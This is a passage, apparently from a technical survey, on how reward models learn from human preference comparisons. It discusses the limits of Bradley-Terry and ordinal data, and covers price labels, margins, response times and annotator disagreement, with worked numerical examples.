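*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty has no effect on a pair of responses when the preference between them is unanimous. If everyone prefers *a* to *b*, the log-odds are infinite, so the Bradley-Terry model fits the data best when the reward gap is infinite. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of *a* by exp(gap/β), which is then infinite for any β, so the language model never produces *b*. This happens whether the preference is about a comma or a dangerous dose.

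Unanimity is common when only a few annotators compare each pair. If 80 per cent of people prefer *a*, there is a 51 per cent chance that three randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it. With one annotator per pair, every recorded preference is unanimous.

Real reward models don't produce infinite rewards, because developers regularise them and the networks don't fit the data perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this underfitting is crucial to keeping the language model close to the reference. They warn that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, loses this protection. When annotators all prefer the same option in a pair, the size of the reward gap depends heavily on the training procedure, which has nothing to do with what annotators value.

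Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also object to how steeply log-odds rise near certainty. Raising the share of people who prefer a reply from 99 to 99.33 per cent increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 50 to 60 per cent. Their alternative uses the preference probability itself. A reply's reward is its average chance of being preferred to a reply drawn from a comparison distribution, so it always lies between 0 and 1. If that distribution contains the two replies in a pair equally often, their rewards differ by 0.49 for the spelling slip, 0.10 for the dangerous dose, and 0.50 for a unanimous preference.

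The KL penalty works again, but the spelling slip still counts about five times as much as the dose. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead adds a term to the training objective that stops reward gaps from growing without limit. Both methods limit the influence of very reliable choices, but neither adds information about importance.

### Two prompts and two developers

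Whitfill and Slocum prove a more general limit on ordinal comparisons, which record only which of two responses is better. No training method that uses only ordinal comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always pick the language model that the developer prefers, however many comparisons it uses.

The proof uses only two language models, which differ on two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and Model B writes the better limerick. Two developers agree on which medical answer and which limerick is better. One cares more about the medical question and prefers Model A overall, while the other cares more about the limerick and prefers Model B. They make the same choice whenever they compare two responses to the same prompt, so they produce identical datasets. A training method given identical data will select the same model for both developers, so one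 of them will get the model they like less.

More comparisons can't help, because the developers agree on all of them. Gambles between responses to the same prompt can't help either. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences over such gambles would reveal the ratios between reward gaps within a prompt, but not how a gap in medical answers compares with a gap in limericks. The wife's insurance bets pose the same difficulty, with states of the world in place of prompts.

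In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other is better on two other prompts by 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is better by 99.6 in total.

The theorem matters only if developers have to trade response quality on one prompt against quality on another. If an available model gave the best response to every prompt, ordinal comparisons would be enough to find it. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order. This is true for best-of-*N* selection, because any increasing transformation of the rewards would leave the same response ranked first. It is not true for training with a KL penalty, where the size of each reward gap determines how far the language model moves.

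Whitfill and Slocum also give evidence that training involves such trade-offs. When they followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27 per cent of the prompts ended higher than it began. This suggests that training improved the fit to some comparisons by worsening it for others, though the higher loss on those prompts doesn't prove that the language model's replies to them got worse.

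"Always" is a demanding standard, though, because a method could fail for the developer who cares most about limericks and still work for nearly everyone else. The theorem also assumes that each label reflects a fixed ranking, so a developer labels the same pair the same way every time. If the labels are noisy, how often each developer chooses the better response might show how much they care, depending on the source of the noise.

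### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing's paper considers annotators with limited attention. Two replies may split the vote because they are almost equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few annotators notice. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The Bradley-Terry model assigns a small reward gap in both cases.

In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing *a* over *b* are

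$$\ell_{ab}=\eta_{ab}+\alpha_{ab}\,(R_a-R_b)$$

*R* is the reward a person would give a reply after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier α measures how strongly the difference in *R* between two replies affects the annotator's choice, and is zero if the annotator misses the difference completely. The default η is a tendency to choose one reply for some other reason, such as its position on the screen or its format.

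Xing proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Take any rewards and any attention multipliers, and set each default to

$$\eta_{ab}=\ell_{ab}-\alpha_{ab}(R_a-R_b)$$

The model then reproduces the observed choices exactly. The 60 per cent preference for the safe dose could come from a reward gap of 0.41 with full attention (α = 1) and no default, or from a gap of 46 with attention of about 0.009. It could also come from a gap of −1, which would make the dangerous reply the better one, with full attention and a default of 1.41 towards the safe reply. If all defaults are zero, the choices show which reply in each pair is better, but not by how much.

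The proof is easy because the model allows a different default for every pair, so it can fit any data. The proof shows that a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't solve the problem without a further assumption about how people judge. It doesn't show that attention and defaults really vary so much.

Low attention also increases the number of judgements needed to learn which reply is better. Suppose there are no defaults, attention is known, and the size of the difference between two replies is known, but not which one is better. With log-odds of 0.41, Xing's bound implies that a developer needs at least 20 judgements to keep the chance of error to 5 per cent. If attention falls to a tenth of its earlier level, the minimum rises to about 2,000.

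Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In the following example, A is the best of three replies and C is the worst. There are no defaults, and a majority prefers the better reply in every pair.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Majority for the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

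If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward of about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero. B ranks first because it beats C by such a wide margin, even though most people prefer A to B. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of rewards fits the data exactly, the fit gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. A would rank first if B and C were compared less than about a third as often as each of the other pairs, so the ranking depends on which comparisons the developer happened to collect.

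Developers can partly test for this. If one set of rewards explains all the choices, the log-odds must add up to zero around any cycle of replies. Here the sum from A to B, B to C and back to A is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. Xing applied the test to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from different language models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2 per cent of the log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations with sampling noise alone. Xing concludes that no single set of scores produced the votes, though the misfit was small. Uneven attention could have caused it, but so could combining votes from different people and prompts.

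Passing the test wouldn't prove the rewards are right. If annotators always favour a familiar format to the same extent, the log-odds can still add up to zero, and the reward model will learn the format as if it were part of what people value.

Separating attention from reward therefore requires another kind of evidence. A developer could point out the dose to annotators and see whether the 60 per cent preference rises. Decision times may also help. In the study with the bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Decision times thus gave some information about the size of the difference, which was almost entirely missing from a single choice.

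### When comparisons do reveal reward gaps

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones. A perfect comparison shows only which of two options has the higher reward. If noise sometimes leads people to choose the other option, the frequency of these errors shows how close the two rewards are. If the noise is logistic and equally large for every pair, and enough people judge each pair, the log-odds of their choices determine every reward difference up to one common scale.

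Under these conditions, Whitfill and Slocum's two developers would no longer produce identical data. The one who cares more about medicine would choose the better medical answer more consistently, and the other would choose the better limerick more consistently. Sun and colleagues' theory similarly assumes that people are more likely to choose correctly when the true reward gap is larger. The dispute is mainly about whether this is true across different kinds of faults. It seems plausible for two replies that differ only in their number of spelling mistakes, but it is much less plausible for a spelling mistake and a hidden medical error, because noticing an error depends on the annotator's knowledge as well as on how much the error matters.

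Even under ideal conditions, large gaps are hard to measure. With 100 judgements per pair, the estimate would be 0.41 (give or take 0.2) for the dangerous dose and 4.6 (give or take 1) for the spelling slip. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards. Developers can estimate a large gap by adding up smaller ones if a chain of comparisons connects the responses.

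Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, so nobody can observe how often people would choose each. A good answer is Sun and colleagues' point that a reward model learns from features that similar responses share. If the replies in each of 1,000 different pairs differ by a spelling mistake, and annotators choose the correctly spelled reply in 990 of them, the model can learn a reward gap of 4.6 without seeing any pair twice. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's estimated reward differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. Their proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the true reward is a smooth function of known features, and training comes close enough to the best fit. But shared features can't correct for annotators noticing some errors more often than others. If annotators often miss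 a hidden dosing error, 1,000 different pairs with that error would just as reliably produce a gap of only 0.41.

Sun and colleagues also suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Rewards differ more on average between such responses, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. These comparisons might also reveal importance. Suppose annotators prefer a safe medical answer to a clean limerick, the clean limerick to a misspelt one, and the misspelt limerick to a dangerous medical answer. The reward gap between the two medical answers must then be larger than the gap between the two limericks. This works only if annotators judge all four responses on the same scale, but they might instead judge each response by the standards of its own task.

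Comparisons can also reveal relative importance when the replies trade one value against another. Suppose annotators choose between a medical answer that gives a safe dose but has a spelling mistake and one that gives a dangerous dose but has no spelling mistakes. Anyone who notices both faults and picks the misspelt answer shows that the dose matters more to them. Using the two gaps from earlier, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that only 1.5 per cent of annotators choose the safe answer. If a fifth of annotators notice the dangerous dose and the rest go by spelling, about 21 per cent would choose the safe answer. A developer who collected this comparison would see that something was wrong with the gaps.

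Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use such trade-offs to learn how much a person cares about each of several named rewards, such as a story's coherence or its imagery. They score both outputs on every reward and model the log-odds of choosing the first as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{d}}{\tau}$$

The vector **d** contains the differences in scores, **w** contains the person's weights, and the temperature τ represents choice noise. Shen and colleagues separate the scale of the weights from the noise by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. If the data determine that **w**/τ is (3, 1), its entries add up to 4, so τ is 1/4 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. As with the drivers choosing routes, correlations between the rewards make the weights harder to learn.

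Shen and colleagues used the estimated weights to combine language models they had trained separately on each reward. They tested the method mainly on simulated users, with 100 comparisons each. The personalised mixture beat an equal mixture of the same models in 91.7 per cent of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1 per cent for image captions and 64.3 per cent for stories. Ordinal choices can evidently contain useful information about relative weights. This is consistent with Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, because Shen and colleagues assume that one set of weights and one temperature apply to every prompt. That assumption rules out the two developers in the proof.

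Shen and colleagues divide the score differences in each comparison by the largest of them, which discards their absolute size. A pair that differs slightly on every reward therefore looks the same as one that differs ten times as much in the same proportions. Because the weights must add up to 1, they also can't show how much a person cares overall. Someone with strong preferences who chooses erratically can have the same weights and temperature as someone with mild preferences who chooses steadily.

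## Measuring the strength of a preference directly

Developers can ask annotators how much a better reply matters instead of inferring it from their choices. Annotators might name a price, give a rating, or say which of two preferences is stronger. Some developers look for signs of strength that require no extra effort from annotators, such as how quickly they choose. All of these methods can provide information that a plain choice doesn't, but that information isn't always about importance.

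### Putting a price on a better reply

Whitfill and Slocum proved that choices between replies to the same prompt can't always identify the model a developer prefers. They suggest also asking for willingness to pay. The annotator picks the better of two replies, then states the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, did this for over 25,000 pairs, which make up the CardinalPrefs dataset. The labellers informally estimated that naming a price took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing.

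In one example, a labeller compared a full answer about data structures with a reply containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The better reply got a value of 6.34. In another example, the better reply, a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family", got 0.13.

Prices have an advantage over ordinary rating scales, because $5 is five times $1, while a rating of 5 needn't mean five times as good as a rating of 1. Whitfill and Slocum therefore fit the reward gap to the price itself. If $w_i$ is the price of moving from reply $y_i$ to reply $y_i'$, they minimise

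$$\sum_i\big(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2$$

Suppose the price is 2 and the current reward gap is 3. The squared error is 1, and training lowers the gap toward 2. The Bradley-Terry loss would keep raising the gap, because that loss uses only the annotator's choice of the better reply.

If many people price the same pair, the best-fitting gap is their average price. Using prices could correct the earlier example, in which a spelling slip counted eleven times as much as a dangerous dose. Suppose everyone would pay 10 cents to avoid the slip, while the fifth of annotators who notice the dose would pay $50 to avoid it and the rest, who see no difference, would pay nothing. The average prices would be $0.10 for the slip and $10 for the dose, so the dose would count a hundred times as much.

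A version of the rule trains the language model directly, as DPO does. It sets β times the change in the log-odds between the two replies equal to the price. With β at 0.1 and prices in cents, a price of 1 cent requires multiplying the odds of the better reply by about 22,000, and a price of 100 cents requires multiplying them by e^1000. Whitfill and Slocum therefore rescale the prices to have the same spread as Bradley-Terry rewards.

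The method provably finds the best available model if the data cover every possible pair and the labeller values money in proportion to the amount.

### Results from training on prices

Whitfill and Slocum first tested whether prices contain information that choices don't. They trained one model on prices and another on choices, then compared both models' reward gaps with held-out prices. The model trained on prices had a 55.92 per cent lower mean squared error. This is good evidence that the prices contain a predictable signal, but weaker evidence that the signal is importance, since a model trained on prices would also learn the labellers' pricing habits, such as paying more for longer replies.

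They also mistakenly object to the Bradley-Terry model because the prices don't follow a logistic distribution. The model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two replies, and it doesn't restrict how reward gaps vary from pair to pair.

Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used two language models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. The labellers also gave a choice and a price for each prompt. Across 401 cases, training on prices favoured the labeller's preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 per cent for prices and 33.3 per cent for choices. These add up to more than 100 because both methods counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. The theory predicts this result, but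 the same person gave the prices and the overall verdict, and may have reached the verdict by adding up the prices. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in pilots and expanded one that looked promising.

The second experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model scored pairs of replies. One training run used the exact gap between the two scores, and the other used only which reply scored higher. Training on gaps produced a 50 per cent higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than training on choices did after more than 14,000. The prices people give are much noisier than these gaps, so the experiment shows how much accurate strength data would help but doesn't show that labellers can supply it.

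The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real prices. The first five rows of the table give the percentage of held-out pairs in which the model ranked the preferred reply higher, with different weightings or selections of pairs.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by price | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
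| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Training on prices shifted learning from style to substance, as Whitfill and Slocum hoped. But random guessing would score 50 per cent on the unweighted rows, so neither model had learned much about which reply people prefer. The results also depended heavily on β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the price-weighted score was 75.6 per cent for the model trained on prices and 47.2 per cent for the model trained on choices. At 0.25, both models ranked only 34 per cent of all pairs correctly. Training on prices did at least as well as training on choices at every setting, but the size of the benefit is unclear because the results have no error bars.

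### What a price measures

A price depends on the buyer's wealth as well as on what they are buying. If one labeller offers $1 and $5 for two improvements and a richer labeller offers $10 and $50 for the same two, they may care equally. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, which makes the two labellers' prices identical. This works if everyone prices a similar mix of pairs. If one labeller saw mostly medical questions and another mostly limericks, the division would remove some of the difference in preference strength that the prices are meant to measure. Each training pair had only one labeller, so nobody can check this by comparing two people's prices for the same pair. On a separate set that several labellers judged, their agreement was about 67 per cent.

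Whitfill and Slocum reply that the combined prices have a single peak and few extreme values, so poor normalisation doesn't seem to have caused trouble. That would rule out a gross mismatch between labellers, but the prices would also have a single peak if the division had removed real differences.

The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis of economic experiments to argue that hypothetical and real payments are fairly similar. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, it would do no harm, because only the ratios between amounts matter. But the ratios would be distorted if people exaggerated more about safety than about style, as they might when naming a large amount makes them look responsible and they don't have to pay it.

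The framing of the question could also affect the values. Some labellers set one reference improvement to 1 and valued the others relative to it, and the dataset combines these values with the prices. Labellers are told to state what they would pay, whereas Whitfill and Slocum want to learn what the developer prefers. For example, a healthy student might pay very little for a correct dose of someone else's medicine.

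They answer the general worry about noise by pointing out that the first experiment included all of that noise and prices still helped. This is a fair answer, at least for the labeller's own preferences.

Even a price that a labeller gives honestly and carefully reflects confidence as well as importance. A labeller who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a dose is dangerous, and who would pay $50 to avoid it if it were, should offer $10. A labeller who is certain the dose is harmful but thinks the harm is worth only $10 should offer the same amount. The price is therefore confidence times importance, like the canteen assistant's 9. To separate them, a developer would have to ask both how likely the dose is to be dangerous and what avoiding it would be worth if it were.

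### Ratings and margins

Many developers already collect ratings of strength, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". One way to use them is to turn each rating into a margin *m*, which training subtracts from the reward gap:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

When the two rewards differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so training with the margin pushes the rewards apart much harder. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond the margin, so the margin isn't a target.

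*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 2 developers found that such margins made their helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two replies were clearly different. The developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset got better results by multiplying the loss by the rating instead, so that a pair with a rating of 3 counts like three copies of the same comparison. This gives higher-rated pairs more influence when the reward model can't fit them all, but it doesn't call for a larger gap. If people split 90 to 10 and all give the same rating, the best gap is still 2.2.

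Both methods treat the ratings as numbers, although "significantly better" may not be three times as strong a preference as "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats them as ordered categories instead. But its middle category covers both replies that are about equally good and replies the annotator can't decide between, so the labels mix importance and confidence before training starts. For example, an annotator would choose it both for two nearly identical limericks and for two treatments for a disease they had never heard of.

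Margins can also help separate a reward gap from choice noise, which plain choices can't do. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* subtracts the margin from the gap and divides the result by a scale *q* that varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose two annotators compare the same replies, with margins of 1 and 3, and the resulting scores are 1 and 0. Then (gap − 1)/*q* = 1 and (gap − 3)/*q* = 0, so the gap is 3 and *q* is 2. Without margins, a gap of 6 and a *q* of 4 would fit just as well, because their ratio is the same.

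This calculation needs at least two comparisons for the same prompt, but most prompts in the paper's data have only one pair of replies. It also assumes the scores are known, but developers observe only choices and ratings. The method therefore estimates *q* from features that prompts share. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the learned scale won 65.3 per cent of comparisons against ordinary DPO, compared with 56.6 per cent when *q* was fixed at 1. The paper does not call *q* annotator noise, because *q* could also reflect errors in the models used to estimate it. In one version of the method, variation in reply length alone can change *q*.

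Some margins contain no information about importance. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, set the margin by how much more likely the reward model is to generate the chosen reply than the rejected one. They interpret this as the model's confidence that the label is right, and require a larger reward gap when confidence is high. Their reward model ranked role-playing dialogue 13 per cent better than a Bradley-Terry model. That may be enough for ranking, but the reward gaps partly reflect the model's confidence, which would mislead anyone who later interpreted them as importance.

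### Comparing preferences with each other

Chittepu and colleagues avoid ratings because people who agree on which reply is better often give it different scores. They propose showing a labeller two preferences and asking which is stronger. If the preference for *A* over *B* is stronger than the preference for *C* over *D*, then

$$r(A)-r(B)>r(C)-r(D)$$

The two preferences can concern different prompts, so one such question about the medical answers and the limericks would distinguish the two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof. Training uses the gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one and holds that margin fixed at each step. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

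In the main test, scores from AI judges determined which preference was stronger. With randomly paired preferences, a 3-billion-parameter model beat ordinary DPO in 62.4 per cent of comparisons, compared with 61.3 per cent when trained on the exact score differences. With 5,000 preferences and GPT-4.1-mini answering the questions, the figures were 62.2 and 56.9 per cent. The method works when the answers are reliable, but no humans answered these questions.

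When Chittepu and colleagues instead compared every preference with the same number of weaker ones, the model's accuracy at picking the better reply rose from 71 to 80 per cent, but the correlation between its reward gaps and the true score differences fell from 0.29 to 0.24. A model's estimates of how far apart replies are can evidently get worse even as it ranks them more accurately.

### ResponseRank

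Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, get rankings of preferences without asking for them. They start from ordinary choices with some sign of strength attached, such as the time each choice took. These signs are hard to compare across people, because a quick reader may take less time over a close call than a slow reader takes over an obvious one. The method therefore has four steps:

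1. Group the comparisons so that the sign means roughly the same thing within each group, for example by annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from strongest to weakest, such as from the fastest choice to the slowest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Adjust the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It fills the places from the top, and each comparison's chance of coming next is proportional to the exponential of its reward gap. For *n* comparisons with gaps $s_1,\dots,s_n$ in ranked order,

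$$P(\text{ranking})=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{k=j}^{n}e^{s_k}}$$

The 1 comes from the imaginary comparison, which pushes every gap above zero so that the chosen reply scores higher. Suppose an annotator makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. If the reward model gives these choices gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the ranking's probability is 0.16. If the gaps are in the opposite order, the probability is 0.04. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer can include choices with no sign of strength.

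Kaufmann and colleagues also wanted to measure whether a model had learned the distances between items' utilities and not just their correct order. For their Pearson Distance Correlation, they take random pairs of items and correlate the size of the true utility difference with the size of the predicted one, ignoring which item is better. A score of 1 means the predicted distances are right apart from their unit, and 0 means they are unrelated to the true ones.

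In the earlier example, the diner's utilities for soup, curry and a banquet were 0, 1 and 10. A model that predicts 0, 9 and 10 gets the order right, but its three distances are 9, 1 and 10 instead of 1, 9 and 10, so its correlation is −0.32. Another model that predicts 0, −1 and −10 gets every preference backwards but scores 1, because its distances match the true ones. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside ordinary accuracy.

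It also requires the true utilities, which nobody has for real annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using a Bradley-Terry model trained on a much larger dataset as a stand-in. That would test whether a method learns Bradley-Terry gaps from less data, but it assumes the disputed claim that those gaps measure preference strength.

### Tests of ResponseRank

In simulations, where the true utilities are known, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model's accuracy and distance correlation. When both used all the data, ResponseRank's distance correlation was 0.68 compared with 0.53 for the Bradley-Terry model in one noisy setting, and 0.56 compared with 0.50 in another. Shuffling the response times lowered ResponseRank's distance correlation to about 0.25, so the improvement came from the times. The grouping also mattered, since ResponseRank did worse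 than the Bradley-Terry model when simulated annotators worked at different speeds and all their choices were ranked together. But the simulation made larger utility differences produce faster choices, so these results can't show that people behave that way.

The test on real annotators used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judge each pair of replies. The table gives scores on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

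| Sign of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response time did no better than a random ranking. Within each annotator's work, time had a correlation of only −0.08 with agreement, but 0.47 with text length. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response time did poorly because the recorded times include other work, such as writing justifications. That is plausible, but there is still no evidence from real language data that response times help. The gain from stated strength was not statistically significant.

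Agreement was the most successful signal, and with it ResponseRank reached the Bradley-Terry model's final score using about 30 per cent fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement takes four judgements per pair, and the Bradley-Terry model used only one of them. The extra judgements don't explain the whole gain, because giving the Bradley-Terry model the agreement scores as target probabilities raised its result by only 0.5 points. ResponseRank was also sensitive to errors in the agreement scores, and fell below the Bradley-Terry model when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of them.

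They also tried four simulated control tasks, including a running robot and a car merging onto a highway, using exact differences in reward to indicate the strength of each preference. Final performance was higher in three of the four. The largest improvement was for a swimming robot, whose average rose from 21 to 168, but with only five runs the margin of error was about 200.

### Strong preferences and easy judgements

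Psychologists usually explain the link between speed and strength with the drift-diffusion model. A person comparing *a* and *b* gathers evidence, which moves a running total up or down until it reaches *c*, when they choose *a*, or −*c*, when they choose *b*. The total drifts at a rate *v* that is proportional to the difference in utility:

$$v=k\,(u_a-u_b)$$

There is also random noise. If its variance is 1 per unit of time, the probability of choosing *a* and the average time to decide are

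$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma(2cv),\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{c}{v}\tanh(cv)$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with 2*cv* as the reward gap. With *c* at 1, raising the drift from 0.5 to 2 raises the chance of choosing *a* from 73 to 98 per cent and cuts the average response time from 0.92 to 0.48. Doubling the drift again halves the time but hardly changes the choices, which are already almost unanimous. Response times could therefore help most when choices are so one-sided that they give little information about the size of the gap.

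Response times can also help distinguish a strong preference from a cautious decision style. Someone with twice the threshold (more caution) and half the drift (a weaker preference) would choose just as consistently but take four times as long.

Response times can't separate the utility difference from *k*, which measures how readily that difference turns into evidence. Annotators see a spelling slip at once, so *k* is large. Evidence about a dangerous dose comes slowly, if at all, and the annotators who take it most seriously may stop to look it up. A ranking by speed would probably put the spelling slip above the dangerous dose. Kaufmann and colleagues list related problems, including that people sometimes deliberate longer when they value both options highly.

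Agreement has the same weakness. Annotators agreed far more about the slip than about the dose, so a ranking by agreement would also put the slip first. Agreement measures more precisely what the Bradley-Terry model already estimates from single choices. This extra precision can help a reward model pick the preferred reply, which RewardBench 2 tests, but it doesn't show which mistakes matter most.

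When a judgement is easy, annotators tend to answer quickly, agree with each other and feel confident. A developer who trains on speed or agreement as "preference strength" may therefore be treating confidence as importance. That confidence is also only about which reply is better, not about whether the underlying value is correct. A direct test would collect some pairs with obvious but minor slips and others with serious medical errors that are hard to spot, then ask experts how much each error matters. If speed or agreement ranked the slips above medical errors that the experts considered more important, it would be measuring ease.

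## What a middling score means when people disagree

Annotators may split evenly over two replies because nobody cares which is chosen, because two camps want opposite things, or because nobody knows which is better. Suppose three groups of a hundred people each compare a pair of replies, A and B. In the indifferent group, the replies differ only in whether they spell "grey" or "gray", and everyone values them equally. In the divided group, half the people prefer A by 10 points and the other half prefer B by 10 points. In the uncertain group, the replies recommend different doses of a medicine, and everyone believes one is better by 10 points but has no idea which.

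All three groups split about 50-50, so a Bradley-Terry model gives each pair a reward gap of zero. The true gaps in the divided group also average zero, so replacing votes with average preference strength wouldn't reveal the conflict. But the groups need different things. Compared with a coin toss, the divided group would gain 5 per person if everyone got the reply they want, and the uncertain group would gain the same from finding the right dose. The indifferent group would gain nothing from either.

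Only the uncertain group has low confidence. A developer might still treat a split over a moral question as a reason for doubt. If a hundred thoughtful people divide evenly over whether shrimp suffering counts, and none seems a better judge than the others, a confidence near 0.5 is reasonable. The same inference makes little sense when people divide over how long a reply should be, because that question may have no single right answer.

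### Unequal stakes

Now suppose half the people prefer A by 10 and half prefer B by only 1. The average gap is 4.5 in favour of A. If each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, the share of choices that go to A is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(10)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-1)\approx\tfrac12(1.00+0.27)\approx0.63$$

The log-odds of 0.63 are about 0.55, so the pooled reward gap is an eighth of the average gap. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, training on the pooled gap multiplies the odds of A by 1.7, compared with 90 for the average gap.

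The loss occurs because nobody can choose A more than 100 per cent of the time. A person who prefers A by 10 moves the pooled share only about twice as far from 50 per cent as a person who prefers B by 1 does, even though the first preference is ten times as strong. If A's supporters preferred it by 1,000 instead of 10, the pooled gap would still be 0.55.

Pooling can also reverse the order of two options. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70 per cent of people mildly prefer a new option, by 1, and 30 per cent strongly oppose it. If the opponents dislike it by 100, its average value is 29.3 below the alternative's. It still wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher.

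For response pairs whose features follow a bell curve, Aouad and colleagues show that the pooled fit weights each person's values by the average variance of their choices. This variance is highest for people who choose almost at random and nearly zero for people who almost always choose the same way. But people with stronger preferences also have larger values, and under the paper's formula the two effects balance when preferences are very strong. These people's influence therefore levels off instead of vanishing, so Aouad and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the fit ignores the people who care most. In their example, the opponents reduce the new option's share from 73 to 51 per cent, however much they dislike it.

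Their remedy, the sign estimator, picks the reward function that matches the most individual choices. This gives the right order if people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. The 10-against-1 population meets that condition, since its halves lie 5.5 above and 5.5 below the average of 4.5, but the 70-30 population doesn't. In a test on simulated personas, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent of pairs. The share of people who choose A over B isn't enough to tell whether values are symmetric for that pair, because 51 per cent could come from a divided population or from one where everyone very slightly prefers A.

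### Why annotators disagree

In real data, annotators fairly often have strong, opposing preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied about 10,000 pairs of replies from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2, with three to five people judging each pair. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where people had at most slight preferences. Some annotators significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

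The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
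| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The causes of the disagreement make this plausible, but each annotator judged a pair only once, so some splits could be choice noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the further possibility that some annotators have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. If a split arises this way, a developer who built a separate reward for each side would be modelling groups that don't exist.

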